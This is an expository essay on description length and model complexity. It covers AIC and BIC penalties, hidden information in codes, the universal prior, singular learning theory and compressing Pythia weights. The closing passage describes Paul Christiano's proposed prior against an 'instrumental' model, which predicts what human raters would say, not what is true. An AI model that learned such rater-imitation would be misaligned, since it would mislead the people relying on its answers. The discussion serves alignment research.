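Boué tests the method on 50 random numbers with eight binary digits each. Encoding them in the parameter takes 50 × 8 = 400 binary digits, or about 120 decimal digits. But AIC adds only 2 to the score for this parameter, compared with 4 for the two coefficients of a line. With 50 points, BIC adds 3.9 for the parameter and 7.8 for the line. Since the formula also fits better than the line, it scores better under both criteria, whatever the data are.

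### How many digits a parameter deserves

Half of BIC, converted to bits, is a code length in which each parameter adds half of log₂ n bits, or 2.8 bits for 50 data points. A parameter is a real number and could have endless digits, but Rissanen explained why most of them aren't worth sending.

Suppose a parameter can lie anywhere in a range of width R, and the analyst rounds it to a grid with spacing d. Saying which grid value it is takes log₂(R/d) bits, so halving the spacing costs one more bit. The finer grid helps because a badly rounded parameter fits the data less well. For ordinary models, the average loss from rounding is about

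$$\frac{n I d^2}{24}$$

in natural-log units, where I is the Fisher information. This measures how sharply a single observation distinguishes between neighbouring values of the parameter, and *A Tutorial on Fisher Information* (2017) covers its use for measuring model complexity in MDL. The sum of the two costs is smallest when

$$d = \sqrt{\frac{12}{nI}}.$$

The standard error of the estimate is $1/\sqrt{nI}$, so the best grid spacing is about 3.5 standard errors. Finer digits mostly record noise in the sample. With four times as much data, the standard error halves and one more binary digit becomes worth stating, which is why the number of bits needed to state the estimate grows as half of log₂ n.

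The coin from the first section can serve as a check. It gave 2,000 ones in 10,000 tosses, and stating that number exactly took 14 bits. But the standard error of the proportion is 0.004, so it is enough to choose the proportion from values spaced about 0.014 apart. There are about 72 such values between 0 and 1, and choosing one takes about 6 bits. The rounding lengthens the encoded data by about 0.7 of a bit on average, so the total length falls by about 7 bits.

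This precision depends on the sample size, n. To respect Grünwald's ban on codes that change with n, an analyst can use a single code that covers every precision by starting each parameter with the number of digits that follow. Stating this number adds a few bits for a handful of digits.

Half of log₂ n is also only the part of a coefficient's code length that grows with the sample size. The rest depends on the width of the range and the amount of noise. Suppose 50 values, recorded in steps of 1/256, scatter around a line with a standard deviation of two steps. If the line may start and end anywhere between 0 and 1, its two coefficients take about 15 bits together, rather than the 5.6 bits given by half of log₂ n for each. Each point's distance from the line then takes about 3 bits to encode.

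| | Parameters | Data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values written out | 0 | 400 | 400 |
| One-parameter formula | 400 | 0 | 400 |
| Line | about 15 | about 152 | about 167 |

The table leaves out the bits needed to write the formulas. With those included, the one-parameter formula would take slightly more bits than the plain list. If the 50 values were random, as in Boué's test, the line would save no bits either, and writing out the values would be the best choice.

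Rissanen's reasoning also gives the right penalty for α if it accounts for how sensitive the data are to α. In the four-step version, the last of the 50 values is the fractional part of $2^{392}\alpha$. Any error in α is therefore multiplied by $2^{392}$ at that point, and getting the value right to within 1/256 requires α to within $2^{-400}$. The half-log formula assumes that each observation adds about the same amount of information about a parameter. That is true of a line's slope, but each new point in the one-parameter formula depends on eight binary digits of α that no earlier point needed. BIC's penalty is too small here because the model violates its assumptions.

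α can have a shorter description than its digits, but only if the data do too, because a short program that prints the digits of α can be turned into a short program that prints the data. For example, one third in binary is 0.010101…, and the three characters "1/3" can replace any number of those digits. But if α is one third, every value in the data is also one third.

Boué also shows that the method is no use for forecasting. He encodes 95 daily values of the S&P 500 index in 760 binary digits, then lets the formula continue past the last encoded day. The output after that day is random within the range of the earlier values. Boué concludes that description length is a better guide to complexity than the number of parameters.

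### Constants that an analyst calls fixed

One can reduce k to zero with an ordinary curve, without using 120-digit numbers. The philosophers Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober called this the sub-family problem in 1994, while arguing that AIC explains why simpler theories predict better.

AIC is meant to estimate predictive accuracy. If we fit a family of curves to one sample, the family's predictive accuracy is the average log-likelihood of the fitted curve on new samples from the same source. The estimate is −½AIC, which subtracts one unit of log-likelihood for each adjustable parameter.

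Suppose an analyst fits a cubic to the data and gets y = 5x³ + 6x² + 2x + 7. The family of cubics has four adjustable parameters, so its penalty is four units. The analyst then defines a new "family" that contains only this curve. It fits exactly as well but has no adjustable parameters, so its penalty is zero. Anyone can avoid the complexity penalty in the same way, using the best-fitting member of the largest family available.

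Banning all curves without adjustable parameters would be a mistake. Fatollahi and Alishahi compare this analyst with one whose theory predicted 5x³ + 6x² + 2x + 7 before the data came in. The curve, the data and the AIC score are the same in both cases, but the fit is strong evidence only for the analyst who predicted the curve, because the other analyst's curve was bound to fit.

In a simulation, they generated ten million data sets of 100 points each from a fifth-degree polynomial with random noise. They fitted a cubic to each data set and then treated that cubic as fixed. On average, the cubic's score overstated its predictive accuracy by 3.9991 units, almost exactly the four units that the relabelling had removed from the penalty.

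Fatollahi and Alishahi also tested a single cubic, −3x³ + x² − 1, chosen because it was close to the true curve. They used only data sets whose best-fitting cubic fell near it. On those data sets, the single cubic beat the family of cubics by an average of 3.22 units. Its score was too favourable by only 0.43, so about 2.8 units of the lead were real. They couldn't simulate an exact match between this cubic and the best-fitting one, but the corrected lead approached 3 units as they required closer matches.

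Forster and Sober had offered a different explanation, using a kitchen scale as an analogy. Suppose the scale shows 7 kg, and we toss a coin and add 10 kg for heads or subtract 10 kg for tails. Over many tosses, the altered readings average out to the right weight. But someone who has seen the coin land heads knows that this reading of 17 kg is too high. They argued that the relabelled cubic's score similarly comes from an unbiased method, but that we can tell it's too favourable because the curve has no adjustable parameters and lies close to the data.

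Fatollahi and Alishahi object that this is just as true of the curve that a theory predicted. They think the comparison should repeat everything the analyst did. With a new sample, the analyst who relabels would have fitted and relabelled a different cubic, and the score averaged over those repetitions is biased. On every sample, the relabelled curve scores at least as well as any particular cubic, and nearly always better. Its average score is therefore higher than the predictive accuracy of even the best cubic.

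We have to use a score to estimate how accurately a curve predicts. The way someone arrived at the curve doesn't change its actual accuracy, but it does determine how good a score we should have expected if the curve were wrong.

A person who receives the message "use the fixed cubic" still has to learn which cubic it is, so the code needs a different message for each cubic that other data might have produced. With 100 points, the cubic's four constants take half of log₂ 100 bits each, ignoring the part that doesn't grow with the sample. The total is 13.3 bits, the same as for picking one item from a list of 10,000. If the analyst's list contained only five models before the data came in, and the predicted curve was one of them, naming it takes 2.3 bits.

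This comparison also covers an analyst who writes down 10,000 fully specified curves in advance and reports the best one as a model with no parameters. None of the curves depends on the data, but the list is long enough for one to fit well by luck. Fatollahi and Alishahi therefore require an independent reason for each candidate, in addition to its being specified in advance. A code has a similar but gradual effect, because each item added to a list with equal probabilities lengthens the code for all the others.

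The relabelled curve fails even more simply under BIC's Bayesian justification. If an analyst spreads prior probability smoothly over all cubics, each individual cubic has probability zero. The fit to the data multiplies that prior, so the curve's probability stays at zero however good the fit is.

Many fixed constants are legitimate. Someone who studies a falling ball can take the acceleration due to gravity from earlier experiments, since other people already have that number and it doesn't depend on what this ball did. The penalty should count a constant if its value came from the data that the model has to explain.

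### A curve that becomes a straight line

Scott DeVito argued in 1997 that Forster and Sober's approach can't solve Goodman's riddle about "green" and "grue", because it presupposes an answer. He reasoned that the number of adjustable parameters seems to depend on how one describes the hypotheses.

The fourth-degree polynomial from the first section can serve as an example. Define a new variable

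$$w = y - \frac{x^4 - 11x^3 + 61x^2 - 101x + 130}{80}.$$

All five data points now have w = 0. The polynomial, which took 44 symbols, has become the flat line w = 0. The old line y = 2x − 2 has become

$$w = \frac{-x^4 + 11x^3 - 61x^2 + 261x - 290}{80},$$

so the two hypotheses have exchanged their appearance of simplicity.

Forster replied in 1999 that "number of adjustable parameters" is a loose name for a quantity that doesn't depend on language. When we fit a family to a sample, the fitted member does better on that sample than on a new one. In Akaike's theorem, k stands for the average difference, which is k units of log-likelihood for a well-behaved family with k parameters. We can calculate this difference from the probabilities of the observations alone, so renaming the variables doesn't change it.

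The reply works against any trick that only rewrites a given family. For example, interleaving the digits of a line's two coefficients turns 0.37 and 0.52 into the single number 0.3572. The formula then has one parameter, but it still describes the same lines, and the average gap is still 2. The reply also accounts for what goes wrong with Piantadosi's formula, which has one parameter but fits the old sample almost perfectly and predicts new values at random, so the gap is far larger than 1.

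It doesn't tell us which families to compare. The straight lines in w are the curves

$$y = a + bx + \frac{x^4 - 11x^3 + 61x^2 - 101x + 130}{80},$$

and both analysts agree that this is a family with two parameters. They also agree that the straight lines in y are a different family with two parameters. What they disagree about is which of these deserves a place among the candidates, and Akaike's theorem takes the list of candidates as given. DeVito's complaint therefore still applies to the choice of the list.

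In this example, counting the symbols in the definition of w resolves the problem. The definition contains the polynomial, whose coefficients came from the five points. Predicting y at x = 10 requires converting w = 0 back into y, which takes all 44 symbols. The change of variable moves the relabelled curve from the sub-family problem into a definition.

Other changes of variable contain nothing from the data. A biologist might plot the logarithm of a bacterial count because growing populations tend to double at regular intervals, and the logarithm turns exponential growth into a straight line. "Take the logarithm" takes a few bits to write in most languages, and the biologist would have chosen it before seeing this dish.

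A third analyst might have used w all along, with instruments that measure it directly. That analyst's count would be correct, and the disagreement would be about reference machines, as in the previous section. But it would be a remarkable coincidence if a variable someone already used contained the one fourth-degree polynomial that passes through these five points.

### What the files don't contain

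Information can also be stored outside anything the formula counts. In early 2001, Mike Goldman offered $5,000 to anyone who could compress a file of random data, and let contestants choose the file's size. Toohey (2025), in *Coding challenge goes wrong*, recounts that Patrick Craig asked whether he could submit several compressed files instead of one, and Goldman agreed.

Craig requested three megabytes of random data and split it into 219 pieces, cutting at the same character each time and removing it. His decompressor joined the pieces and put the character back at each join. The 218 cuts removed 218 bytes, and the decompressor was shorter than that, so the pieces and decompressor together were smaller than the original data, but Goldman refused to pay.

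The missing information was in the lengths of the pieces. A computer's file system records where each file ends, but that record isn't part of the file's stated size. The pieces averaged about 14,000 characters, and stating a length of that size takes about 15 bits. Each cut removed one character, which saved only 8 bits, so it increased the total by about 7 bits if one counts the boundaries.

More frequent cuts wouldn't have helped. Each of the 256 possible characters turns up about once in every 256 positions. Even if you cut at every occurrence, recording the distance to the next one takes about 9.4 bits on average, while removing the character saves only 8. The loss per cut falls to 1.4 bits but never becomes a gain. The file names also held information, because the decompressor used them to order the pieces.

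Whether Craig deserved the money depends on what the two men agreed to, and judged only by the size of the files, he had a case. But as a claim about compression, his entry makes the same mistake as the analyst in the first section who uses commas without counting them. A prefix code prevents this mistake. Even for a single file, the file system records the length, which takes about 22 bits for a three-megabyte file, and contests usually don't count those bits.

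Content is much easier to hide in the decompressor. Someone could "compress" an encyclopaedia to one byte by putting it inside the program that unpacks it. Compression contests therefore count the program's size too. In the Calgary Compression Challenge, which ran from 1996 to 2016, contestants submitted an archive containing both the compressed data and the program. The program could read only the other files in that archive. Otherwise, it could have used material already on the judge's computer, such as a spelling checker's list of English words.

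The Hutter Prize, which rewards the compression of text from Wikipedia, also counts the decompressor's size. According to the contest's page, *Human Knowledge Compression Contest*, Artemyi Margaritov won €8,260 for beating the previous baseline by 1%. If the decompressor didn't count, anyone could match that improvement by moving 1% of the archive into the decompressor.

No contest can count everything the decompressor relies on, since it needs a processor and usually an operating system, which together act as the reference machine. The organisers can only fix these before the contest starts and let every contestant use the same ones. The machine still isn't neutral, but nobody can add content to it after seeing the text.

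### Where the model ends and the data begin

After minimizing the total length of an honest two-part code, one might hope to use the model's share of that length to measure the regular structure in the data. The rest would be noise.

The string of 10,000 bits with 2,000 ones shows the difficulty. The first two rows of this table use different coin-tossing models, and the other two move the border as far as it will go in each direction. The figures leave out fixed instructions, such as the routine for decoding coin tosses.

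| Model | Model bits | Data bits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A coin with a rounded bias of about a fifth | 6 | 7,220 | 7,226 |
| All strings with exactly 2,000 ones, equally likely | 14 | 7,213 | 7,227 |
| This particular string | 7,226 | 0 | 7,226 |
| Any universal computer | 0 | 7,226 | 7,226 |

The second model uses all 14 bits for the number of ones, but excluding strings with a different number makes up for most of the extra bits. The third model contains the compressed string, while the fourth treats the same compressed string as a program, which counts as data. All four let a reader reconstruct the string with practically the same total number of bits, but the share counted as the model ranges from none to all of them.

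In *Two problems for sophistication* (2015), Peter Bloem, Steven de Rooij and Pieter Adriaans examine attempts to find a unique border between structure and noise. They use "sophistication" as a general name for measures of the structure in a string. Such a measure is usually the length of the shortest model whose total description length is within a few bits of the best. Bloem and his colleagues conclude that many existing proposals are unsound, and suggest that an objective measure may be impossible.

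The last row of the table shows a problem that arises if a universal computer counts as a model. The computer is always among the best models, and its length is the same for every string, so every string, including the complete works of Shakespeare, has the same small amount of structure.

A natural repair is to admit only models that finish on every input, which rules out a universal computer. But a universal computer can be given a time limit, so that it runs any program for at most $2^{2^{100}}$ steps and prints a zero if the program hasn't finished by then. This limited machine always finishes, and the limit takes only a few symbols to write down. It is as good a model as the universal one for any string with a shortest program that finishes within the limit, which includes every string anyone could produce by computation in practice. Under the repaired definition, therefore, only strings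 that take unimaginably long to compute from their shortest programs can count as structured.

We could also exclude such machines by hand, or require the total to be as small as possible with no tolerance, but then a few bits can determine which model is chosen. Suppose that in one language the rounded coin has a total of 7,260 bits, including the fixed instructions, and the single string has a total of 7,263. The coin is chosen, and the model's share is small. In a second language, the instructions for the coin might be five bits longer, which raises its total to 7,265. The single string is then chosen, and the model's share is more than 7,000 bits. The invariance theorem limits how much the smallest total can change between languages, but not how much the division of that total between model and data can change.

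The border between model and data still matters in practice if their bits count differently. Suppose someone worries about complex models and counts each model bit twice. In the table, the total is now 7,232 for the rounded coin, 7,241 for the exact count of ones, and 14,452 for the single string. The total for the universal computer is still 7,226, apart from its fixed instructions, so an analyst can avoid the extra penalty by calling the whole description data. If all bits count equally, moving a bit from model to data doesn't change the total.

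That separates these cases from Piantadosi's parameter at 2.8 bits, the relabelled cubic, the variable w and Craig's files. In each of those, a person who received only what the analyst had counted could not reconstruct the data. The missing digits, coefficients or piece lengths add a definite amount to the penalty, and counting them removes the advantage. Here, a reader can reconstruct the string from any row of the table, so more complete counting cannot correct any effect that the choice of row has on the total.

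## Does a hypothesis gain from having many encodings?

The four rows of the last table are four encodings of the same string, and each takes about 7,226 bits. A rule that scores a string by its shortest encoding uses only one of them, while the universal prior adds up the probabilities of all the programs that print the string. If all four encodings had exactly 7,226 bits, together they would contribute as much probability as a single encoding of 7,224 bits, because $4 \times 2^{-7226} = 2^{-7224}$.

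Two bits hardly matter here, but some hypotheses have an enormous number of encodings. If each encoding adds to a hypothesis's probability, someone might try to make the hypothesis more probable by creating more encodings of it.

### The shortest encoding or the sum

Nate Soares (2022), in *K-complexity is silly; use cross-entropy instead*, argues for the sum. He is interested in functions, such as sorting a list, which many different programs can compute. In place of a function's Kolmogorov complexity, which depends only on the shortest of these programs, Soares would use

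$$-\log_2 \sum_{p \text{ computes } f} 2^{-|p|},$$

which is minus the logarithm of the probability that a random program computes f. He calls this a cross-entropy because it measures, in bits, how surprised a predictor that starts from random programs would be to learn that f is the true function. If only one program computes f, the two measures agree. Two programs of 17 bits count for as much as one of 16.

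The two rules can make opposite predictions. In one of Soares's examples, the data have ruled out all but four programs. One is 4 bits long and predicts that the next bit is 0, while the other three are 5 bits long and predict a 1. Using only the shortest program gives a prediction of 0, but adding up the probabilities gives 1/16 for a 0 and 3/32 for a 1, so the predictor expects a 1 with a probability of 60%.

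Soares's main reason for preferring the sum is that programs contain arbitrary conventions. For example, a program that draws a room might need three bits to specify which of the eight corners is the origin of its coordinates. But if any corner will do, eight equally long programs draw the same picture, and adding their weights cancels the three bits. Soares thinks physics supports using the sum, because we can't write down the state of the universe without choosing an origin, an orientation and many other conventions, and the laws work equally well whichever we choose.

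Reviewers of the post agreed with the mathematics but objected that specialists already knew it. One had learned it as a basic point in a university course. Commenters told Soares about a theorem that limits how much the choice between the two rules can matter, and he added it to the post.

### What the coding theorem guarantees

The theorem is Levin's coding theorem, which the first section mentioned briefly. *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* states it for finite strings as

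$$-\log_2 m(x) \le K(x) \le -\log_2 m(x) + c,$$

where m is the universal prior and c depends on the reference machine but not on x. The first inequality holds because the shortest program is one of the terms in the sum. The second is more surprising. If a crowd of long programs gives a string a high probability, the string must also have a short program.

Leon Lang (2025), in *The Coding Theorem*, proves this by constructing the short program.

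1. Run all programs in parallel, one step at a time.
2. Whenever a program p halts and prints x, add $2^{-|p|}$ to a running total for x. This total climbs towards m(x).
3. Each time the total for x passes a new threshold $2^{-k}$, give x a new codeword of k + 1 bits that neither begins nor extends any earlier codeword.
4. To decode a codeword, repeat the whole procedure until it assigns that codeword, then print the string that received it.

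By the Kraft inequality, there are enough codewords if the Kraft sum is at most 1. If $2^{-k}$ is the highest threshold that x passes, its codewords contribute at most $2^{-(k+1)} + 2^{-(k+2)} + \ldots = 2^{-k}$ to the sum, and $2^{-k}$ is at most m(x). The values of m(x) for all strings add up to at most 1, so the Kraft sum does too. The shortest codeword for x is at most two bits longer than $-\log_2 m(x)$, and the decoder adds a fixed number of bits.

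If c is 10 bits, the shortest program for any string supplies at least 1/1,024 of the string's total probability, so all the longer programs together can't improve the string's score by more than 10 bits. Soares replies that this still allows a factor of about a thousand, and he thinks longer programs give our universe a good part of it. His claim is hard to check, because changing the reference machine can easily shift a comparison by ten bits too.

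The theorem requires self-delimiting programs. Lang notes that it holds only up to a logarithmic error for programs without that restriction. The theorem also fails for the variant of the prior that forecasters use, which counts every program whose output starts with x. Péter Gács proved this in 1983, disproving Levin's conjecture that the gap between the shortest program and the sum would stay within a constant there too. *Sequence Prediction based on Monotone Complexity* uses Gács's result to show that this gap has no upper limit.

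Scoring by the shortest program alone has another defect for forecasting. A short program can print zeros forever, so 1,000 zeros and 1,001 zeros will typically have the same shortest program and the same score. But 1,000 zeros followed by a one also has a positive score. The scores of the two continuations then add up to more than the score of the original 1,000 zeros, which probabilities can't do. *Sequential Predictions based on Algorithmic Complexity* proves that this happens at almost every step of any computable sequence, although the excess shrinks towards zero.

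Functions may be a more serious exception, and they were Soares's original subject. Lang's *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* (2025) points out that the proof requires recognising which programs produce x. That is easy for a finite string, since one can wait for a program to halt and read its output. But a function can have infinitely many inputs, and no algorithm can decide in general whether a program gives the right output for all of them, so the running totals in step 2 are unavailable. Lang thinks the theorem probably fails for functions, though he leaves open the possibility of a different proof. If he is right, a function could get nearly all its probability from many long programs and have no short one.

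Lang also shows that the summed prior for hypotheses depends heavily on the machine. In his setting, a program starts with a description of a hypothesis, and random bits then determine what data that hypothesis generates. If the machine accepts a description only when it appears twice in the program, a hypothesis with a single 100-bit description has a probability of $2^{-200}$ instead of $2^{-100}$. The ratio between the two probabilities grows without limit as descriptions get longer.

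The two machines' predictions still differ by at most a constant factor. Different priors can even give identical predictions. Suppose hypothesis C tosses a fair coin to decide whether to behave like hypothesis A or hypothesis B. Giving A, B and C a probability of 1/3 each leads to exactly the same predictions as giving A and B a probability of 1/2 each. The difference between these priors matters for naming the most probable hypothesis, though not for forecasting.

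### Dead code

The easiest way to give a program more encodings is to add text that never runs. Lucius Bushnaq's *Does the Solomonoff Prior Double-Count Simplicity?* starts with a 1,000-bit program and pads it to 2,000 bits with an arbitrary string. There are nearly $2^{1000}$ ways to do this, and every padded version prints the same thing. Bushnaq asks whether these extra encodings already favour simple programs before the prior penalises length.

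Suppose the markers around the dead code take 10 bits. That leaves 990 bits for padding, so there are $2^{990}$ padded versions, each with a probability of $2^{-2000}$. Together they have a probability of $2^{-1010}$, while the original program has $2^{-1000}$. The padding therefore raises the hypothesis's probability by about 0.1%, as much as shortening the program by 0.0014 bits would. A commenter gives the general formula, in which markers of g bits multiply the probability by $1 + 2^{-g}$. Another points out that a 2,000-bit rival can use the same padding, so the ratio between the two hypotheses stays at $2^{1000}$.

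Bushnaq then considers a prior with no explicit penalty for length, which gives equal weight to all programs up to some enormous limit ($10^{90}$ bytes in his example). If the limit were only 5,000 bits, the 1,000-bit program would have $2^{3990}$ padded versions of exactly that length. A 2,000-bit rival would have less room for padding and only $2^{2990}$ versions. The shorter program is again ahead by a factor of $2^{1000}$.

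A lemma in Lang's proof explains why the two priors agree. If we feed a machine an endless series of fair coin tosses, the probability that the series starts with a particular L-bit program is $2^{-L}$. Everything after that program is padding that the machine never reads. The universal prior's penalty for length is therefore a count of padded versions, so the prior counts simplicity only once. An analyst who counted the padded versions and then also penalised the length of the working part would count it twice, and the ratio in the example would become $2^{2000}$.

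One commenter in the thread goes further and claims that every probability distribution over programs has to penalise length at least exponentially, because the number of programs grows exponentially with length. This is true of the average program of a given length, but it doesn't constrain how individual programs rank. The same is true of the weak form of Occam's razor in the second section.

Padding could help a favoured hypothesis if the language allowed it more padding than other hypotheses. On Müller's machine with s built in, for example, any padding can follow the single bit 0, so half of all 5,000-bit programs print s. But that advantage comes from the choice of machine, and padding gives a hypothesis almost no advantage in a language that treats all programs alike.

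### Getting the bits back

A technique called bits-back coding shows that having several encodings can produce a real saving. Suppose a hypothesis has two 17-bit codewords, A and B, and the sender also has to transmit a file. The sender looks at the next bit of the file and transmits A if it is 0 and B if it is 1. The receiver decodes the hypothesis, sees which codeword the sender used and writes down that bit of the file. The 17 bits have delivered the hypothesis plus one bit of the file, so the hypothesis itself took only 16 bits. That is exactly the length the sum gives:

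$$-\log_2\left(2^{-17} + 2^{-17}\right) = 16.$$

This also works if the codewords have different lengths. With codewords of 17 and 18 bits, the sender should use the shorter one two thirds of the time. The average length is then 17.33 bits, but each choice of codeword carries an average of 0.92 bits of the file, so the hypothesis takes a net 16.42 bits, compared with 17 if the sender always used the shorter codeword.

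To save the bit, the sender needs something else to transmit, and the receiver has to know that the two codewords mean the same thing. If the hypothesis is the whole message, it takes 17 bits. The designer of the code could also save the bit directly by replacing the two 17-bit codewords with one 16-bit codeword, which takes up the same amount of the Kraft sum.

Geoffrey Hinton and Drew van Camp applied this idea to neural networks in 1993. A network computes its output from its input through intermediate units, and adjustable numbers called weights determine what each unit does. If a layer has ten such units, we can put them in any of 3,628,800 orders without changing the function the network computes, as long as each unit keeps its weights. A sender who lists the weights in one order therefore uses 21.8 bits to specify an order that doesn't affect the function, and bits-back coding recovers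 those bits.

But the units can be ordered in the same number of ways in every network of this shape with ten different units, so the 21.8 bits cancel when we compare two of these networks, just as the dead code did. A function gains an advantage over other functions only if it has more redundancy than they do.

### Volume in place of a count

A function that needs only three of the ten units has that extra redundancy. If the network ignores the outputs of the other seven units, the weights feeding into them can take any value. Because weights are continuous, we can't count the settings that work, but we can measure their volume. The random networks of Mingard and colleagues, described in the second section, produced simple functions more often for this sort of reason.

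Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed, describes how this volume shrinks as the standard gets stricter. Let V(ε) be the volume of weight settings whose loss, or average error, is within ε of the best. For small ε,

$$V(\epsilon) \approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}\left(\log\tfrac{1}{\epsilon}\right)^{m-1}.$$

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, and the whole number m affects only the slower logarithmic factor. A smaller λ leaves more of the volume as the tolerance shrinks. With two weights, $w_1$ and $w_2$, the coefficient can take quite different values.

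| Loss near the best setting | Settings within the tolerance | λ | λ log₂ n for n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $w_1^2 + w_2^2$ | A disc of radius $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ | 1 | 13.3 bits |
| $w_1^2$ | A strip of width $2\sqrt{\epsilon}$ | 1/2 | 6.6 bits |
| $w_1^4$ | A strip of width $2\epsilon^{1/4}$ | 1/4 | 3.3 bits |

The last column comes from a theorem by Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*. They construct a two-part code for a sender and receiver who have agreed on the shape of the network and share a list of probability distributions it can express. The distributions are spaced about as finely as n data points can distinguish. A distribution that takes up a share V of the weight space gets a codeword of about $-\log_2 V$ bits. This is the sum over encodings again, with volume replacing the number of programs. The spacing shrinks in proportion to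 1/n, so the codeword grows as λ log₂ n.

In an ordinary statistical model, λ is half the number of parameters, which gives the ½ log₂ n bits per parameter from the previous section. Neural networks usually have a smaller λ, so counting their weights overestimates their complexity. The proof assumes that the data points are independent and that the network can express the true distribution exactly. Neither assumption is realistic for language.

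The advantage from volume grows with the amount of data, while a shorter program's advantage in the universal prior is fixed. If two solutions fit equally well and their coefficients differ by 10, the one with the smaller coefficient gains another 10 bits every time the amount of data doubles. A better fit can still outweigh this advantage. Suppose the solution with the larger coefficient fits each data point better by 0.01 in natural-log units. Its advantage in fit grows in proportion to the number of data points, n, while its disadvantage from volume grows only with log n, so it overtakes the other solution at about 9,100 data points.

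### Longer programs with more room

Murfet and Troiani (2025) show in *Programs as Singularities* that the learning coefficient can diverge from program length. They extend the set of ordinary Turing machines to a continuous space of noisy ones, which sometimes misread a symbol of their own code. An ordinary machine is a point in this space where the chance of a misreading is zero. Two algorithms that compute the same function can have regions of different shapes around them, so Bayesian inference can favor one even though both always make the same predictions.

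Error correction is one way this can happen. Suppose a machine misreads one symbol of its program with probability q, and a single misreading spoils the output. The output is then wrong with probability q, and a loss that squares this error is about q². If the program instead reads the symbol three times and uses the majority result, the output is wrong only if at least two readings fail. This has probability of about 3q², so the loss is about 9q⁴. If we tolerate a loss of 0.0001, q can be as high as 0.01 in the first program and 0.058 in the second. The symbol's contribution to λ falls from 1/2 to 1/4.

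Majority voting makes a program longer. Take a program of 100 symbols that each contribute 1/2, for a total λ of 50. Suppose a voting routine adds 20 symbols and reduces the contribution of each of the first 100 to 1/4, but doesn't protect itself. If the contributions add up, the new total is 100/4 + 20/2 = 35. With enough data, Bayesian inference will favour the 120-symbol program over the 100-symbol one.

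Daniel Murfet therefore rejects the common view that the simplicity bias of Bayesian statistics is just a bias towards short descriptions. His argument is convincing for noisy Turing machines, but it doesn't establish how much error correction matters in a trained neural network. *Interpretability for Turing Machines* (2026) works in the opposite direction and tries to recover a machine's internal structure from the same geometry, the shape of the loss around it. It does this with susceptibilities, which physicists use to describe how a system responds to small disturbances. Bushnaq (2025), in *From SLT to AIT*, connects singular learning theory to algorithmic information theory by deriving a bound on the prediction error of Bayesian neural networks. The bound also applies to data unlike the training data.

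### Rounding the weights of language models

Urdshals and colleagues tested whether the learning coefficient tracks how far one can compress real networks. They used Pythia, a family of language models trained on the same text in the same order. The models they tested have between 14 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and they used copies saved between training steps 2,000 and 90,000.

For each copy, they rounded every weight to one of a limited number of evenly spaced values. They then looked for the smallest number of values that kept the increase in loss to 0.5. A copy that needs more values is harder to compress. They estimated the learning coefficient separately, by sampling weights near the trained ones and measuring how much the loss rose on average.

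Over long stretches of training, the number of values needed rose linearly with the estimated coefficient. The fits had an R² of at least 0.98, where 1 is a perfect fit, but they excluded copies outside those stretches. Other kinds of compression gave weaker results. When the researchers replaced weight matrices with products of smaller ones, models with larger coefficients were mostly harder to compress, but the relationship flattened late in the largest model's training. Removing attention heads from the network gave curves too irregular to compare with the coefficient.

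The high R² is less impressive than it looks because, in most of the models, the coefficient and the number of values needed both rise smoothly during training. Urdshals and colleagues report that plotting compressibility against the training step gives similar curves, so any other quantity that rises steadily during training might fit about as well. A harder test would compare networks with the same loss and the same amount of training but different coefficients.

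The estimates also seem too small. They are in the hundreds, even for models with billions of weights. The paper's approximate formula for the number of bits needed per weight is λ/d times log₂(1/ε), where λ is the coefficient, d is the number of weights and ε is the tolerance. For a coefficient of 500, 6.9 billion weights and a tolerance of 0.5, that gives less than a ten-millionth of a bit. The formula is meant for much smaller tolerances, but the researchers themselves call the estimates unrealistic and say they depend on the settings of the sampling method. The experiment supports using the coefficient to rank copies of one model from different stages of training, but it doesn't give a usable description length in bits.

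### Flat minima and rescaled weights

The idea that solutions are simpler when they take up more of the weight space is older than these tests. In 1997, Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed looking for flat minima, regions where the loss stays low even if the weights change a little. Weights in such a region can be specified with fewer digits, which makes their description shorter. Later researchers often measured flatness by how sharply the loss curves upwards around the trained weights.

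Laurent Dinh and colleagues showed in 2017 that this curvature can change greatly while the function stays the same. Suppose a tiny network multiplies its input by b, replaces negative results with zero and multiplies the rest by a. For positive a and b, the function depends only on the product ab. If the loss is (ab − 1)², the settings a = b = 1 and a = 10, b = 0.1 both minimize it and give the same function. But the steepest curvature is 4 at the first setting and about 200 at the second. An analyst who ranks networks by curvature can therefore make one look 50 times sharper by rescaling its weights.

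The curvature describes the area around one encoding, but the function's probability depends on the volume around all of them. That volume includes the whole curve ab = 1, so it is the same whichever point on the curve training reached. The learning coefficient is also the same at both settings, 1/2, because the strip of good settings narrows in proportion to √ε everywhere along the curve. The estimates in the Pythia experiment are not fully independent of the encoding, because the sampling method penalises distance from the trained weights, and rescaling the weights changes those distances.

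A more drastic change of parameters can alter the coefficient itself. Suppose a weight w is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1. It has a 0.1% chance of being within 0.001 of zero. If the designer replaces w with u³ and makes u equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1, that chance rises to 10%, even though the network can still express the same functions. A loss of w² becomes u⁶, and λ falls from 1/2 to 1/6.

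This gain is real, because random values of u do produce those functions more often. Priors that assign the same probabilities whichever parameter the designer uses, such as the Jeffreys prior, would remove it. Urdshals and colleagues deliberately keep it, since their code counts a function as simple if a large share of the settings of the network's chosen parameters produce it. As with any code, this is reasonable only if the designer chose the network, including the switch to u³, before seeing the data.

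## What does a hypothesis gain by conditioning on agreement between its parts?

A hypothesis with many encodings is more probable because random draws produce it more often. A designer can also raise a hypothesis's probability by repeating part of a draw whenever it fails to produce that hypothesis. AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano built a prior on this idea in 2021. It draws one group of parameters once, then draws a second group repeatedly until the two groups together meet a condition. He hoped this would remove the instrumental model's advantage over the intended model.

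### Why the instrumental model is shorter

In Christiano's example, a system receives video from the last few days and answers questions about what will happen next, such as whether Alice will take the train home tonight. People who have seen the later video write the training answers.

As in the first section's example, the two models share a world model, and the instrumental model needs only a short instruction to use the world model's predictor of people. The intended model's translation rules take many more bits because the meanings of words are mostly arbitrary.

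The intended model describes language twice, once in its translation rules and once in its model of people, because the people in the world model use language. Christiano wanted to specify language first and then use it to narrow down the possible models of people.

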